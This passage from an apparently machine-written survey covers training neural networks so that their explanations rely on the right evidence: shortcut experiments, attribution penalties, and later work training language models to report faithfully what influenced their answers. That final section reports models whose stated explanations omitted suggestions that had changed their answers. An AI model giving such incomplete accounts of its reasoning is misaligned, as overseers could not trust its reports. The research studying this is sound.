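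Another version of ExpO is designed to make explanations more stable. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), it reduced the average distance between the explanations of neighbouring digit pictures from 6.94 to 0.0008, with accuracy still at 99 per cent. But this version discourages the output from varying near each picture, which also makes gradients smaller. An explanation map that is almost zero everywhere will hardly change, so the drop may exaggerate the benefit.

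### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Many of these studies report better accuracy or better-looking heatmaps, but few check both as well as what the network relies on. To check all three, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted small pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had to name the type of clothing, and the exact outline of each item was known.

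Most of the training sets included one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the pictures. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images, with four additions to the loss:

| Objective | What it asks of the network |
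|---|---|
| Sufficiency | give the right label when only the clothing is visible |
| Uncertainty | give every class the same probability when the clothing is hidden |
| Invariance | have no attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | have a heatmap that matches the outline of the clothing |

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the outline to create altered training images, while invariance and alignment constrain the heatmap directly. During training, the heatmap is the absolute value of the gradient, scaled to sum to 1.

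Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy on test pictures in which the shortcut was random, so that it could not help the model. Sufficiency raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6. For each objective, they reported results for the λ that did best on these same pictures. A developer with only the biased data could not choose λ that way and would probably see smaller gains.

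Sufficiency worked best for the coloured square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, because hiding everything except the clothing also hides those shortcuts. It helped less with the tint, which remains visible on the clothing. Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy, and the benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were used together.

The results for plausibility were almost the reverse. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly. The improvement was clearest for SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the gradient itself. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which test the network by altering its input, showed smaller and less consistent improvements. This suggests that training changed the gradients more than it changed the network's use of the clothing.

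To check that use directly, Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks only the clothing or only the shortcut and calculated

preference for the clothing = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

Sufficiency most reliably shifted this preference towards the clothing, again for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller, less consistent effects.

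Their test of faithfulness combines deletion tests in both orders:

score = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

M_i is 1 if the network still gives its original label after i of the n steps when the most relevant pixels go first, and 0 otherwise. L_i is defined the same way, except that the least relevant pixels go first. The cube gives the early steps more weight, and a higher score is better.

Invariance and alignment improved faithfulness in only some cases. When the backgrounds matched the clothing 95 per cent of the time, sufficiency made the convolutional network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, yet the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. The combined objective had a similar result with the square. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that, with the square, the heatmaps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had.

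A network that relies on a small square is also unusually easy to explain, because removing the square immediately changes the label. Networks trained on partly blank pictures may also keep their labels after more pixels are removed, which would lower the score even if the heatmap were accurate. But the results were similar when Dembinsky and colleagues added noise to pixels instead of blanking them.

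### How a heatmap can improve without the network changing

The three-input network shows how an attribution penalty can miss a shortcut completely. Suppose x1 and x2 are now two copies of the source tag, x3 is the horse, and a developer marks both tags as irrelevant. At (1, 1, 1), removing both tags lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.2. But the gradient there is (0, 0, 0.2), so the penalty on x1 and x2 is already zero and does not push training to change the network.

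In pictures without tags, the gradients for x1 and x2 are 1, so a penalty there would detect the problem. But an annotator who marks visible tags would leave those pictures unmarked. Even marking the empty corners might not help. A network could compute

max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.5)

which is 0 without tags and 1 with both. Its gradient is zero in both cases, although the score depends on nothing else.

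Invariance and alignment have the same weakness. The three-input network's scaled gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 1), which puts all the attribution on the horse and matches the outline perfectly. Integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), with only 17 per cent on the horse, so a penalty based on it would detect this shortcut but require much more computation.

Sufficiency avoids the problem because it tests the output. With the tags hidden, the input is (0, 0, 1) and the score is 0.2. If the network answers "horse" only when the score is above 0.5, it makes an error, and training will increase the effect of x3. But a network can satisfy sufficiency and still use the shortcut. If it answers "horse" whenever a picture contains a horse or a tag, it will be wrong about a tagged picture of a car.

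### Right reasons and wrong reasons

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising wrong reasons does not teach a network the right ones. A network that cannot use one shortcut may find another, and people can point out the right evidence more easily than they can list every possible mistake. They add that if developers already know the shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler, as the skin-lesion results suggest. They also object that heatmaps are unreliable and that the two terms of the loss can push the weights in opposite directions, leaving the network stuck.

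Their own method alternates between two stages. The first stage trains the network on the labels as usual. The second shows the network only the marked part of each picture and adjusts an added layer so that the internal features of the full picture become more like those of the marked part.

In one test, Tao and Shokri trained a network to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. They then tested it on the heads alone. After training on 100 drawings, the network was 62.3 per cent accurate with labels only, 60.6 per cent with a gradient penalty and 81.3 per cent with their method. With 1,000 drawings, of which only a tenth were foxes, their method had no advantage.

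Ruling out one wrong rule can still leave others, but a penalty can also cover everything outside the right evidence. Ross and colleagues tested this on tiny pictures whose class could be determined from the four corners. By penalising reliance on all the other pixels, they reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Invariance uses the same idea, but its weak results on the clothing pictures suggest that it is less dependable on harder tasks.

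The objection about opposing directions is weaker, because when a shortcut reduces the prediction error, a useful penalty has to push the other way. Tao and Shokri did get higher accuracy from separate stages than from joint training with 500 drawings (87.4 per cent compared with 79.6 per cent), but the two were practically equal with 50 drawings. Their method also trains on pictures that show only the marked evidence, as sufficiency does, and this may account for much of its success.

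Even correct marks may leave out information a network needs. Belsare and colleagues trained both of their networks to locate the objects mentioned in a question before training them to answer it. One network still learned the shortcut of ignoring "left of". The marks showed which objects were relevant, but not how to use their positions.

### Accuracy and interpretability together

Li and colleagues conclude from several of these uses that interpretability and performance do not conflict and can improve together. ExpO supports this best, since it made explanations more accurate and more useful to people without reducing the model's accuracy, though mainly on tabular data with at most about 100 features. The teacher networks and mixed pictures are much weaker support, because they show that explanations can help train a more accurate model, which may be no easier to understand than before.

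The clothing experiment also gives little reason to expect accuracy and heatmap quality to improve together. The objective that most improved accuracy was not the one that most improved the heatmaps, and none of the objectives made a noteworthy difference to accuracy on pictures without a shortcut. Stopping a model from using a shortcut can even lower its accuracy on data that contain the shortcut. Li and colleagues are right that both can improve, but an improvement in one is not evidence that the other has improved.

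### Training language models to explain themselves

In text classification, people have long supplied the targets by marking words. For example, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) cites work on detecting abusive language that set the target to 1 for toxic words and 0 for words naming a group of people. Its own method obtains the targets from large language models, which saves people the work of marking words but could pass on those models' mistakes.

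In newer work, researchers measure a model's behaviour and train the model to describe it correctly, rather than training the model to behave in line with a given explanation. For example, they can ask the model a question with and without a suggested answer. If its answer changes, the correct explanation is that the model relied on the suggestion.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies this to models that write out their reasoning and then state what they relied on. When training covered the reasoning but not the final statement, the reasoning acknowledged 77 per cent of the suggestions that had changed the answer and 32 per cent of those that had not. The final statement still acknowledged none of the 52 suggestions in the test that had changed the answer. Training the final statement directly gave a balanced accuracy 0.12 higher than training the reasoning did. Balanced accuracy here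 is the average of the accuracy on suggestions that changed the answer and the accuracy on those that did not.

Training a model to explain its behaviour may also change that behaviour. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, and researchers train it to say that the hint changes its answer. If the trained model answers B either way, that explanation is now false. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations fit its current behaviour better than they fit the original behaviour, which supplied the training labels. It reports that the explanations follow such changes even though the labels stay fixed, which would not happen if the model had only memorised the labels.

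These targets are harder to match with an answer that is only plausible, because they come from what the model did, not what people expected. But each label covers only the hint or suggestion that researchers removed, so a model can match every label and still omit an influence that nobody tested.
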